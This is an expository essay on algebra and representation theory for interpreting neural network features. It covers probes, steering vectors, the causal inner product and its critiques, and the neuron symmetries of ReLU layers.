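# Algebra and representation theory for interpreting learned features in neural networks

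## What are a group, a representation and a feature?

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose its general shape, and an automatic procedure tunes the numbers until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody decides what any particular number should mean. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out afterwards. Its basic unit is the feature, which is roughly a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as the language of a text or whether a noun is plural.

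Researchers constantly use the word "feature" without agreeing on what kind of mathematical object it names. One proposal is to define it using algebra. Groups describe symmetries, and representation theory studies how symmetries act on vector spaces, the kind of space in which a network computes, so a feature may be an object algebraists have already named.

### Layers, weights and activation space

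A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and returns σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix, b is a list of numbers, and σ is a fixed function applied to each entry. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of W and b are the weights. During training, a number called the loss measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the weights are fixed, while the activations, the numbers that the layers output, vary with the input. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output.

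If a layer outputs n numbers, each input to the network gives a point in the n-dimensional space ℝⁿ, called the layer's activation space. Two layers of the same width have different activation spaces, and a direction that means something in one need not mean anything in the other.

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate layers of the kind above with attention layers that carry information between positions in the text. The text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets its own activation vector. Researchers most often study the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and writes to.

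### What researchers mean by a feature

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that introduces mathematicians to AI safety, defines a feature as "a hypothesized variable or property a network represents in its activations". It is "hypothesized" because a feature is a guess about the network until somebody tests it.

His example is grammatical number. To continue "The keys on the table ..." with "are" rather than "is", a language model must use the plural number of "keys", although the nearest noun, "table", is singular. Let h be the model's activation vector at the last token. We can look for a linear function ℓ, that is, a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, and a threshold c such that ℓ(h) > c whenever the subject is plural. Such an ℓ is called a probe. We can also look for a vector v such that replacing h by h + v raises the probability of "are" relative to "is". Such a v is called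 a steering vector.

The two experiments find different kinds of "plural direction", since ℓ maps a vector to a number and v is a displacement within the space. Converting one into the other requires choosing an inner product, a way of measuring lengths and angles. Levine also cautions that a probe may predict the plural from something merely correlated with it, and that only an intervention on the activations can show that the network uses the direction. The term "linear representation hypothesis" covers several competing claims about these issues.

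In the example, replacing "keys" with "key" changes the correct verb, and reversing the replacement restores the original sentence. Group theory studies transformations like this one, which can be repeated, combined and undone.

### Groups and their actions

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves the relevant structure of the object as it was. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees or a flip about one of its axes. It also looks the same after any sequence of these, and each of them has an inverse. The definition of a group keeps these facts and drops the triangle. A group is a set G with a rule that combines any two elements g and h into a third, gh, such that:

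- (gh)k = g(hk) for all g, h and k;
- some element e, the identity, satisfies eg = ge = g for every g;
- every g has an inverse g⁻¹ with gg⁻¹ = g⁻¹g = e.

The products gh and hg can differ. If they are always equal, the group is called commutative, or abelian. The smallest nontrivial group has two elements, "do nothing" and "switch", as in switching a word between singular and plural. The cyclic group Cₙ consists of the numbers 0 to n − 1, added as on a clock, so that n counts as 0. The symmetric group Sₙ consists of all the ways to reorder n items. S₃ therefore has six elements: the identity, three swaps of two items, and two cyclic shifts.

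A group in this sense specifies only how its elements combine, and a group action adds a rule for how they move the points of a space. It assigns to each g in the group and each point x of the space a new point g·x, with e·x = x and (gh)·x = g·(h·x). One group can act on many spaces. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* gives the example of rotations, which can turn a point on a circle, a point in the plane or a whole photograph.

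A group representation is a group action on a vector space in which every group element acts by a linear map. In coordinates, it assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each group element g, with ρ(e) the identity matrix and ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). Two representations that differ only by a change of basis are equivalent, and algebraists treat them as the same for most purposes.

The same space can hold different kinds of quantities. Two numbers in ℝ² may be the coordinates of an arrow, which a rotation mixes, or a temperature and a pressure, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The rotation group has a different representation on ℝ² in each case. Representation theory appeals to interpretability researchers partly because it classifies quantities by how they change rather than by the space they are stored in.

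The word "representation" has different meanings in machine learning and mathematics. In machine learning, it usually means a network's activations for some input, and a feature has a "linear representation" if something like a probe or a steering vector works for it. In mathematics, a linear representation is a group acting by matrices, whether or not a network is involved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), a study of small networks trained to multiply group elements, has a footnote on its first page warning readers of the difference. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* uses the term more broadly, to include actions that are not linear. It is safest to use "group representation" only for a family of matrices, "activations" for the numbers inside a network, and "linear representation" only in the name of the linear representation hypothesis.

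One more definition connects groups with functions, and so with networks. Suppose a group acts on the inputs of a function f by ρ₁ and on its outputs by ρ₂. The function is equivariant if

f(ρ₁(g)x) = ρ₂(g)f(x)

for every g and x, so that transforming first and computing afterwards gives the same result as the reverse order. A program that outlines the objects in a photograph should be equivariant under shifts, since the outlines ought to move with the picture. A program that only names the object should be invariant, which is the special case where ρ₂(g) does nothing.

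Ordinary layers are equivariant for some actions and not for others. ReLU applies the same function to each coordinate, so shuffling the coordinates before applying it gives the same result as shuffling them afterward. However, ReLU is not equivariant for rotations. A quarter turn sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which ReLU changes to (0, 1), but applying ReLU first and then turning gives (−1, 1).

### Three coordinates and six permutations

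The group S₃ acts on ℝ³ by permuting the three coordinates. Each of its six elements is represented by a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Does this representation contain smaller ones?

An invariant subspace is a subspace that every ρ(g) maps into itself. ρ(g) may move vectors within the subspace but not out of it. A group representation is irreducible if its only invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. "Irreducible representation" is usually abbreviated to "irrep".

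The representation that permutes three coordinates is not irreducible. The line through (1, 1, 1) is invariant because reordering three equal numbers changes nothing. The plane of vectors whose coordinates add up to zero is also invariant because reordering does not change a sum. Every vector is the sum of a vector on the line and a vector in the plane, in exactly one way, and no permutation turns one part into the other. For instance, (7, 1, 1) = (3, 3, 3) + (4, −2, −2), where the first part repeats the average of the coordinates and the second contains their deviations from it.

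The plane cannot be split further, so it is irreducible. A split would require a line in the plane that every permutation preserves. The swap of the first two coordinates preserves only two lines in the plane, the one through (1, −1, 0), which it reverses, and the one through (1, 1, −2), whose points it fixes. A cyclic shift preserves neither, since it sends (1, −1, 0) to (0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −2) to (−2, 1, 1). Viewed along the line through (1, 1, 1), the three coordinate axes appear as arrows at 120 degrees to each other. The cyclic shifts rotate this figure and the swaps reflect it, so S₃ acts on the plane as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle.

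S₃ has one more irrep, the sign irrep, which does not occur in ℝ³. It assigns the 1 × 1 matrix +1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The other two are the trivial irrep (the line, where every element acts as 1) and the plane, so the three irreps have dimensions 1, 1 and 2. The list is complete because, over the complex numbers, the squared dimensions of a finite group's irreps add up to the number of elements in the group, and 1² + 1² + 2² = 6.

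Algebraists use characters to compare group representations without choosing a basis. The character of a representation ρ is the function that sends each group element g to the trace of ρ(g), the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The three swaps all have the same character value, and the two cyclic shifts also share a value, so a small table can list all the values.

| | Identity (1 element) | Swaps (3) | Cyclic shifts (2) |
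|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial irrep | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign irrep | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Plane | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Permuting three coordinates | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the sum of the trivial row and the plane row. We can find this decomposition from the table without any geometry, because the characters of different irreps are orthogonal. Multiplying the last row by an irrep's row, adding over all six elements and dividing by six gives the number of times that irrep occurs. The result is (3 − 3 + 0)/6 = 0 for the sign irrep and (6 + 0 + 0)/6 = 1 for the plane. The character of a real d-dimensional representation of a finite group never exceeds d, and equals d only where ρ(g) is the identity matrix. Chughtai and colleagues base their account of how a network can multiply group elements on this fact.

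### Three theorems and their uses

By Maschke's theorem, every finite-dimensional group representation of a finite group over the real or complex numbers is a direct sum of irreps, as it was in the ℝ³ example. In a suitable basis, all the matrices ρ(g) are block-diagonal with the same block sizes, and each block gives an irrep. The proof starts with any inner product and averages it over the group, which produces an inner product that the group preserves. The vectors perpendicular to an invariant subspace then also form an invariant subspace, so the space splits into the two, and each can be split in the same way until only irreps remain.

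This argument relies on the group being finite. The shears, which send (x, y) to (x + ay, y) for any real number a, form an infinite group that preserves the horizontal axis but no other line through the origin, so the plane can't be split into two preserved lines. Maschke's theorem is useful for interpretability because it guarantees that when a finite group acts linearly on activation space, the space splits completely into irreps.

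By Schur's lemma, a linear equivariant map from one irrep to another is either zero or invertible, and it can be invertible only if the two irreps are equivalent. Over the complex numbers, a linear equivariant map from an irrep to itself multiplies every vector by the same number. So an equivariant linear layer cannot carry information from one kind of irrep to another, and within a single irrep it can only rescale. For S₃ acting on three coordinates, a general 3 × 3 matrix has nine free entries, but one that commutes with all permutations has only two, a common value a on the diagonal and a common value b off it. This matrix multiplies vectors on the line by a + 2b and vectors in the plane by a − b, so the layer has one free number for each of the two irreps.

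The group Fourier transform applies the same splitting to functions on the group itself. A function f on S₃ is six numbers, one for each permutation. It might be the activation of a single neuron, recorded as the input runs through the six elements. The transform assigns to each irrep ρ, of dimension d, the d × d matrix

F(ρ) = Σ f(g)ρ(g), summed over all g in G.

For S₃ the result is two single numbers and one 2 × 2 matrix, again six numbers in all, and nothing gets lost. The inverse formula is

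f(g) = (1/|G|) Σ d · trace(ρ(g⁻¹)F(ρ)), summed over all irreps ρ,

where |G| is the number of elements in the group. This also explains the squares in the earlier count: an irrep of dimension d accounts for d² of the |G| dimensions in the space of functions. For the cyclic group Cₙ, the complex irreps are the functions ρₖ(t) = e^(2πikt/n), and the transform is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform (up to a choice of sign in the exponent), with k as the frequency.

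Irreps let us describe a table of learned numbers by its frequencies. A network trained on a group has such a table in its first layer. Each row lists the numbers for one group element, so each column is a function on the group. Chughtai and colleagues measured what share of the table belongs to each irrep. They point out that random numbers would give an irrep of dimension d a share of about d²/|G|. This is two thirds for the two-dimensional irrep of S₃, so a large share for a large irrep is weak evidence until the share expected by chance is subtracted.

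### Real and complex irreps

The activations of ordinary networks are real numbers, but the theorems are simplest over the complex numbers, and the choice affects which representations are irreducible. For example, rotating the plane by an angle θ that is not a multiple of 180 degrees moves every line through the origin, so there is no invariant line over the real numbers. The rotation sends (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). Over the complex numbers, it multiplies the vector (1, −i) by e^(iθ) and the vector (1, i) by e^(−iθ), so each vector spans an invariant line. The plane is therefore irreducible over the reals but splits into two one-dimensional irreps over the complex numbers.

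The cyclic shifts in S₃ form the group C₃, which acts on the plane inside ℝ³ by rotations through multiples of 120 degrees. C₃ has two real irreps, of dimensions 1 and 2. The squares of these dimensions add up to 5, but the group has 3 elements. Its complex irreps have dimensions 1, 1 and 1, whose squares do add up to 3. So the sum-of-squares check can fail over the real numbers, as Chughtai and colleagues note for cyclic groups. Under all of S₃, the plane is irreducible even over the complex numbers, because the argument that no line is preserved by all six permutations also works there.

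Schur's lemma changes too. According to *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, the linear equivariant maps from a real irrep to itself form a space of dimension 1, 2 or 4. For S₃ on its plane the dimension is 1, and only rescaling is possible. For C₃ it is 2, because turning the plane by any angle at all commutes with turning it by 120 degrees. (Dimension 4 involves the quaternions, a number system larger than the complex numbers.)

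In a network's real-valued activations, a frequency of a cyclic group of order n, other than zero and (for even n) n/2, appears as a plane with a cosine along one axis and a sine along the other. The symmetry does not determine the direction of the cosine axis within the plane.

### When an irrep occurs more than once

Suppose an activation space holds six numbers, a weight and a width for each of three objects, and S₃ acts by shuffling the objects. The three weights split into an average and a plane of deviations, and so do the three widths. The trivial irrep and the two-dimensional irrep therefore each occur twice.

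The group action does not determine how to separate the two planes. The natural choice is to put the deviations in weight into one and the deviations in width into the other, but we make that choice because we know what the numbers mean. The deviations of "weight plus twice the width" from its average change under shuffling in exactly the same way, so they give another copy of the same irrep. So does any other linear combination of weight and width whose coefficients are not both zero, which means there are infinitely many copies.

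Together, the copies of the two-dimensional irrep span the same four-dimensional subspace however they are chosen, and the copies of the trivial irrep likewise span a two-dimensional one. Algebraists call these isotypic subspaces. An irrep of dimension d that occurs m times has a unique isotypic subspace, of dimension md. The division of this subspace into m single copies is unique only when m = 1, as it was for S₃ on three coordinates.

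This limits what we can learn about the keys from symmetry. The group with two elements has two irreps, both one-dimensional. One is trivial, and in the other the non-identity element acts as −1. If switching between singular and plural acted linearly on a language model's activation space, the space would split into a part that stays the same and a part that changes sign, with grammatical number in the second part. But if that part had twenty dimensions, every line through the origin in it would be a copy of the same irrep, so the group's action would not single out any line as the plural direction.

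All of this assumes a linear action on the activations, and it is easy to construct one that fits a given set of them. Suppose we collect the activation vectors of a few hundred sentences, each in a singular and a plural version, in a space with several thousand dimensions. If the vectors are linearly independent, there is always a linear map that exchanges every singular vector with its plural partner, whatever the network is doing, and by Maschke's theorem the space then splits into irreps. The fit alone is therefore not evidence about the network. We would have some evidence if the same map also exchanged the vectors of sentences that were not used to choose it, and more if changing the activations along the sign-changing part changed the verb the network predicts.

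The group Fourier transform calls for similar care because it applies to any function on a group, even a random one. The result is a discovery when a few irreps account for nearly all of the function, as Chughtai and colleagues report for their small networks. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool, rebuilds activations from a few entries of a learned list of directions. Levine questions whether it recovers features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates in which the activations are merely easier to describe. The same question applies to groups, irreps and characters, which may describe what trained networks have learned or only what people can write down about them.

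## Is a feature a direction, a probe or a subspace?

Researchers usually state the linear representation hypothesis in wording that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022: neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) found five papers that used the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. But "direction" can mean the plural probe from the example of the keys, the plural steering vector, or something else, and these objects behave differently when the coordinates change.

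### Four claims under one name

The oldest version is the claim that when two inputs differ in only one feature, the difference between their activation vectors, h₁ − h₀, is roughly the same vector v for every such pair. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" should roughly match the step from "man" to "woman". Many steering methods rely on this by averaging the differences over many pairs and adding the result to new activations.

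The displacement is much more constant in some cases than in others. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, got 75% of analogies right on one test of this kind and fewer than 30% on a larger one, according to Lee and colleagues. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied the language model Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. Braun also found that vectors estimated from different kinds of prompts pointed in different directions yet worked about equally well, which makes it hard to call any one of them *the* direction of the behaviour.

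In the second version, a feature can be read out, meaning that for some probe w and number b, w·h + b gives the feature's value or at least has the right sign. (The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries of w and h and adds up the results.) This doesn't require constant displacements, since the plural sentences can lie anywhere on their side of the threshold.

In the third version, an activation is a sum h = c + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each feature has its own vector Wᵢ and a strength xᵢ. There may be more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. The strengths cannot always be recovered from the activation. For example, three feature vectors of equal length in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, add up to zero, so an input with all three features at strength 1 has the same activation as an input with none. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a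 Language Model Store*, therefore distinguish representing features linearly from reading them out linearly.

The last version allows a feature to occupy a subspace of several dimensions. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires a plane rather than a single direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this version is still a linear claim, because an invertible linear map takes planes to planes just as it takes lines to lines.

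### All features, or only some?

Each version has a strong and a weak form, terms that Lee and colleagues take from Smith (2024). The strong hypothesis is that networks represent *all* the features they use as linear directions, and the weak hypothesis is that they represent *some* features this way.

The strong form is falsifiable, and as stated it is probably false. Besides the circular days of the week, Lee and colleagues cite work by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Some of these networks encode a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. A defender can accommodate the circles by allowing planes as well as lines, but that changes the original claim.

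The weak form is much harder to refute because it covers only "some" features. One convincing example makes it true, and no number of failures after that can make it false. Lee and colleagues doubt that it counts as a hypothesis. They propose testing one claim at a time, for a fixed model, place in the model, feature and distribution of inputs. The claim must also specify whether it concerns how the feature is formed or whether the network uses it. A feature is linearly formed if some matrix W and vector b make the average error of Wh + b no larger than a stated tolerance. The network uses it if a specified intervention on h changes the output in the way the feature predicts.

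How well a linear probe works can depend on how the feature is described. Nanda and colleagues studied OthelloGPT, a small model that others had trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer. The players alternate, so a black stone is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and only the description in terms of "mine" and "yours" was linear in the activations.

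The result can also depend on the relation and the training data. Merullo and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, found that the relation between a country and its capital was linear but the relation between a company and its chief executive was not. Relations tended to be linear when their terms often occurred together in the training text.

### Changing the coordinates

Suppose we describe the same activations in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. Differences between activations change by the same matrix, because Ah₁ − Ah₀ = A(h₁ − h₀), so a steering vector v becomes Av. A probe must still return the same number, so its new coefficients w′ must satisfy w′·Ah = w·h for every h. This gives w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. If we also shift all the activations by a fixed vector t, the shift cancels in differences, and we can adjust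 the probe's constant b to compensate.

| Version | What stands for the feature | The same thing after h′ = Ah + t |
|---|---|---|
| Constant displacement | a vector v | Av |
| Linear readout | a probe w with a constant b | A⁻ᵀw, with constant b − (A⁻ᵀw)·t |
| Sum of feature vectors | vectors Wᵢ, with an offset c | AWᵢ, with offset Ac + t and the same strengths |
| Several dimensions | a subspace U | the image of U under A |

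For example, let A = diag(2, 1/2), and let v and w both be (1, 1). Before the change, the readout w·v is 2 and the cosine between the two lists of numbers is 1. Afterwards, v is (2, 1/2) and w is (1/2, 2). The readout is still 1 + 1 = 2, but both lists now have length √4.25, so their cosine is 2/4.25, or about 0.47.

Only our description of the activations and the feature has changed. So whether the probe and the steering vector point the same way depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the activations. Using the probe's coefficients as a steering vector is arbitrary for the same reason. In the old coordinates it means adding (1, 1), which raises the readout by 2. In the new ones it means adding (1/2, 2), which is (1/4, 4) in the old coordinates and raises the readout by 4.25.

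Steering vectors and probe weights are different kinds of object, but researchers often treat them alike because a computer stores each as a list of d numbers. Yao and colleagues cite a study in which Bhalla and colleagues add both to a model's activations and compare their directions by cosine. Yao and colleagues also discuss the finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction governs whether a chat model refuses a request. Arditi and colleagues use two interventions, both of which work. They add a vector to the activations as a displacement, so its length matters, and separately remove the activations' component along the line spanned by that vector, which does not depend on its length.

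### No rule turns every probe into a steering vector

Copying the coefficients fails, but perhaps some cleverer rule f could assign a steering vector f(w) to every probe w without depending on the coordinates. Such a rule would have to satisfy

f(A⁻ᵀw) = A f(w)

for every invertible A. In the language of groups, f would be equivariant under the group of all invertible matrices, which acts on steering vectors by A and on probes by A⁻ᵀ. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions the only such rule sends every probe to zero.

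Suppose f is linear and A doubles every vector. The condition becomes f(w/2) = 2f(w), but linearity gives f(w/2) = f(w)/2, and both can hold only if f(w) = 0. Nonlinear rules need a longer argument because some of them, such as dividing w by its squared length, satisfy the condition for this A.

The general proof uses the changes of coordinates A that leave a given probe w unchanged, meaning A⁻ᵀw = w. For these, the condition becomes f(w) = A f(w), so every such A must also leave f(w) unchanged. It remains to show that only the zero vector is unchanged by all of them.

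Let w be the probe on the plane that returns the second coordinate. The shears (x, y) → (x + ay, y) leave w unchanged. For a ≠ 0 they move every point that is not on the horizontal axis, so f(w) must lie on that axis. The stretch (x, y) → (2x, y) also leaves w unchanged, and it moves every point on the horizontal axis except the origin, so f(w) = 0.

The argument in d dimensions is the same. For nonzero w, let K be the set of vectors on which w gives zero, a subspace of dimension d − 1, and choose a vector u outside K. Every vector has the form αu + k with k in K. For any κ in K, the linear map that sends u to u + κ and fixes every vector in K preserves the reading. It sends αu + k to αu + ακ + k, so a vector fixed by all these maps has α = 0 and lies in K. The linear map that fixes u and doubles every vector in K also preserves the reading, and the only vector in K it fixes is zero. Hence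 f(w) = 0 for every nonzero w. Doubling all vectors gives f(0) = 2f(0), so f(0) = 0 as well. In one dimension, the argument fails because K contains only zero, and f(w) = 1/w for nonzero w is a valid rule.

Converting a probe into a steering vector therefore requires additional structure, usually an inner product. In coordinates, an inner product is given by a symmetric matrix M with x·Mx > 0 for every nonzero x, and the inner product of x and y is x·My. It turns the steering vector v into the probe Mv and the probe w into the steering vector M⁻¹w. When the coordinates change, M becomes A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹. In the example, M starts as the identity matrix and becomes diag(1/4, 4), which correctly takes the steering vector (2, 1/2) to the probe (1/2, 2).

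If we instead leave M as the ordinary dot product, the conversion gives consistent results only under changes of coordinates that preserve lengths. Under a uniform rescaling, it still gives the same direction, but not the same vector. Yao and colleagues observe that the dot product can enter even earlier, when researchers fit a probe with the usual penalty on large coefficients, because the size of the coefficients depends on the coordinates. Averaging differences to get a steering vector doesn't use an inner product.

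The theorem applies to a single probe on its own. A full set of d linearly independent probes, one for each of d features, does determine steering vectors, because for each feature exactly one vector raises that feature's reading by 1 and leaves the other d − 1 readings unchanged. Other features can therefore supply the extra information needed to determine a steering vector, and the best-known attempt to choose an inner product for language models starts from this idea.

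### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, study the last step of the network. The model turns the text x into a final activation vector λ(x), and it has a learned vector γ(y), called the unembedding, for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y is the next word is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

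The log odds of "are" against "is" are exactly λ·(γ("are") − γ("is")). The difference between two word vectors therefore acts as a probe on the activations of texts, and the difference between "are" and "is" gives us a plural probe without any fitting.

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. A concept W has an unembedding direction γ̄(W) if, for every pair, the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of γ̄(W). The same probe then predicts the choice within every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair.

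For steering they need a direction in the space of texts. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary freely of each other, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable. The steering direction λ̄(W) is the one along which texts differ if they differ in the probability of W but not in that of any concept separable from it. It satisfies

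λ̄(W)·γ̄(W) > 0 and λ̄(W)·γ̄(Z) = 0

for every concept Z that is separable from W. Adding a multiple of the gender vector then changes the odds of "queen" against "king" and leaves those of "roi" against "king" as they were.

Training does not determine an inner product for these vectors. If we replace each γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β and each λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), then for a given x the product λ(x)·γ(y) changes by the same amount for every word y. This leaves the probabilities, and so the training objective, unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement that the directions of any two causally separable concepts be orthogonal. They call an inner product on word-vector differences that meets this requirement a *causal inner product*.

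Their main theorem is that such an inner product correctly converts probes into steering vectors. It assumes that every concept W comes with d − 1 others, each separable from W, whose directions together with γ̄(W) form a basis of the space. Then λ̄(W) = Mγ̄(W), up to a positive factor. This is because the inner product with γ̄(W) and the dot product with λ̄(W) are both linear functions that are positive on γ̄(W) and zero on the other d − 1 directions. They therefore agree on the basis up to a positive factor, and so on the whole space up to the same factor.

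To find M from its definition, one would need the directions of a great many concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this with a further assumption: if we draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its scores λ̄(W)·γ and λ̄(Z)·γ for separable concepts are independent. Learning that a random word is French should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (The proof needs only that the scores are uncorrelated.) Suppose also that d mutually separable concepts have directions that form a basis, and let G be the matrix with these directions as columns, each scaled to length 1 under M. Then

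M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors and D is some diagonal matrix with positive entries.

A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and orthogonality imposes only d(d − 1)/2 conditions, which leaves the d entries of D undetermined. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these entries. They set D to the identity, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. Using this inner product is equivalent to *whitening* the word vectors, which means changing coordinates so that their covariance matrix is the identity. In the new coordinates, a concept's probe and steering vector coincide. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this whitened space as a shared space for texts and words.

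This M changes in the required way when the coordinates do, so it avoids the arbitrariness of the ordinary dot product. But it depends on the vocabulary, in which a rare word fragment counts as much as "the".

The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. According to Lee and colleagues, the experiments found linear directions for gender, translation, word forms, plurality and country-capital relations, but none for part-whole relations. Park and colleagues also report that directions built from word pairs worked as both probes and steering vectors, and that the causal inner product reflected the semantic structure, with separable concepts nearly orthogonal.

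### Almost everything is orthogonal after whitening

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this orthogonality is to be expected whether or not a model has learned anything. They mainly criticize a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to concepts such as "mammal" and "animal". The objection also applies to the original paper, since both papers whiten the word vectors.

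Golechha and colleagues reran the follow-up's code with other words. They first tried emotions. Words for joy should have scored negatively on a sadness axis, but they clustered around zero. They then made up categories from unrelated words, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories showed the same orthogonality as the animals. The animal words still showed it when a random, untrained matrix replaced the model's word vectors.

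The number of dimensions is part of the explanation. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, d is 4,096, so a typical cosine is about 1/64, or 0.016. The measured cosines would have to be clearly smaller than that to be evidence of anything learned.

If the space had as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular and equally long, whatever the model had learned. Every invented hierarchy of categories would then satisfy the follow-up's theorem. Real models have fewer dimensions than words, so the effect is only approximate.

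In the same extreme case, where all word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the step from "king" to "queen" would be perpendicular to the step from "man" to "woman", and gender would have no direction. Whitening also pushes different pairs of the same concept apart. If these pairs still point in similar directions in a real model, especially pairs that nobody used to estimate the concept's direction, that would be better evidence than right angles between concepts, which whitening can more easily explain.

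The emotion results are consistent with the theorem, because a causal inner product must make separable concepts orthogonal but may make other concepts orthogonal too. They do show that orthogonality is weak evidence of separability. The same problem affects the steering experiments. Since λ̄(W) = Mγ̄(W), W and Z are orthogonal exactly when steering W leaves Z unchanged. If nearly all concepts are orthogonal, the absence of side effects is to be expected, even when steering a nonsense concept. Some side effects are also desirable, since making a text sadder should make it less joyful.

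Lee and colleagues describe one response from the follow-up paper. It showed that the step from the "animal" vector to the "mammal" vector is nearly orthogonal to the "animal" vector, and that this no longer holds when a random vector r replaces "animal". Lee and colleagues are not convinced, and the arithmetic supports their doubt. With m for "mammal", the random version computes (m − r)·r = m·r − r·r. In high dimensions m·r is close to zero, so the result is close to −r·r, which cannot be zero, and the control was therefore bound to fail the test.

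A reader commenting on the post pointed out a weakness in the critics' plots. The words for mammals are also used to calculate the "animal" direction, so they land on the expected side of the plot by construction, and so do the words of any nonsense category. It is hard to say what result would have counted against either side.

None of this affects the theorems, which are conditional on the concepts and assumptions holding. Yao and colleagues credit the original paper with turning a vague dispute into a specific one about which inner product the orthogonality claim relies on.

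### The last layer and the others

The derivation relies on the formula for next-word probabilities, so it covers only the final activation vector, which the model compares with the word vectors. It also applies only to concepts that a pair of single words can express. Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear which pair would define truthfulness or sycophancy.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from layers before the last. Lee and colleagues find that studies of sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and refusal tend to get the best results from probing and steering in the middle layers. In one broad comparison on a 28-layer model, the fifteenth layer was best. The nonlinear arrangements in their collection turned up most often in the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones. They list this mismatch as an open problem. The theorems of Park and colleagues therefore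 don't justify applying the hypothesis to a middle layer, although many papers invoke it without saying which layer they mean.

Lee and colleagues sketch a way to unify the versions in any layer. They read the feature as h·v and steer by adding αv, which raises the reading by αv·v, a positive amount whenever α is positive. This is correct, but using the same list of numbers as both probe and steering vector already assumes that the inner product is the ordinary dot product. The result also holds for every nonzero v, including one unrelated to what the network computes. A middle layer has no vocabulary of its own whose covariance could define a replacement for the dot product, so the inner product there must come from elsewhere.

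## How much of a network's internal geometry is fixed by what it computes?

Many settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, yet the middle-layer activations for two inputs can be perpendicular under one setting and nearly parallel under another. A property that differs between such settings, like this angle, isn't determined by the function. This limits how much the function can help us choose an inner product for a middle layer.

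### Reordering and rescaling neurons

If we swap two neurons in a hidden ReLU layer, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, only the numbering changes. We can also rescale a neuron, since ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for every positive c. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the next layer receives the same input.

Rescaling a neuron can change the angles between activation vectors without changing the network's output. Suppose two inputs give the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. Tripling the first neuron's activation and dividing its outgoing weights by three turns these vectors into (9, 1) and (3, 3), whose cosine similarity is about 0.78.

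Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, put such changes into one definition. The *intertwiner group* of σ, the layer's activation function, consists of the invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

A linear change before σ has the same effect as a linear change B after it, which the next layer can undo by absorbing B⁻¹ into its weights.

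For ReLU, the group contains only reorderings, positive rescalings and their combinations. Let aᵢ be the i-th column of A and eᵢ the i-th coordinate vector. Setting x = −eᵢ gives ReLU(−aᵢ) = 0, so A has no negative entries. Setting x = eᵢ then gives B = A. Setting x = eᵢ − eⱼ gives ReLU(aᵢ − aⱼ) = aᵢ, so aⱼ is zero wherever aᵢ is positive. Since A is invertible, each of its rows therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, so A is a reordering combined with positive scale factors.

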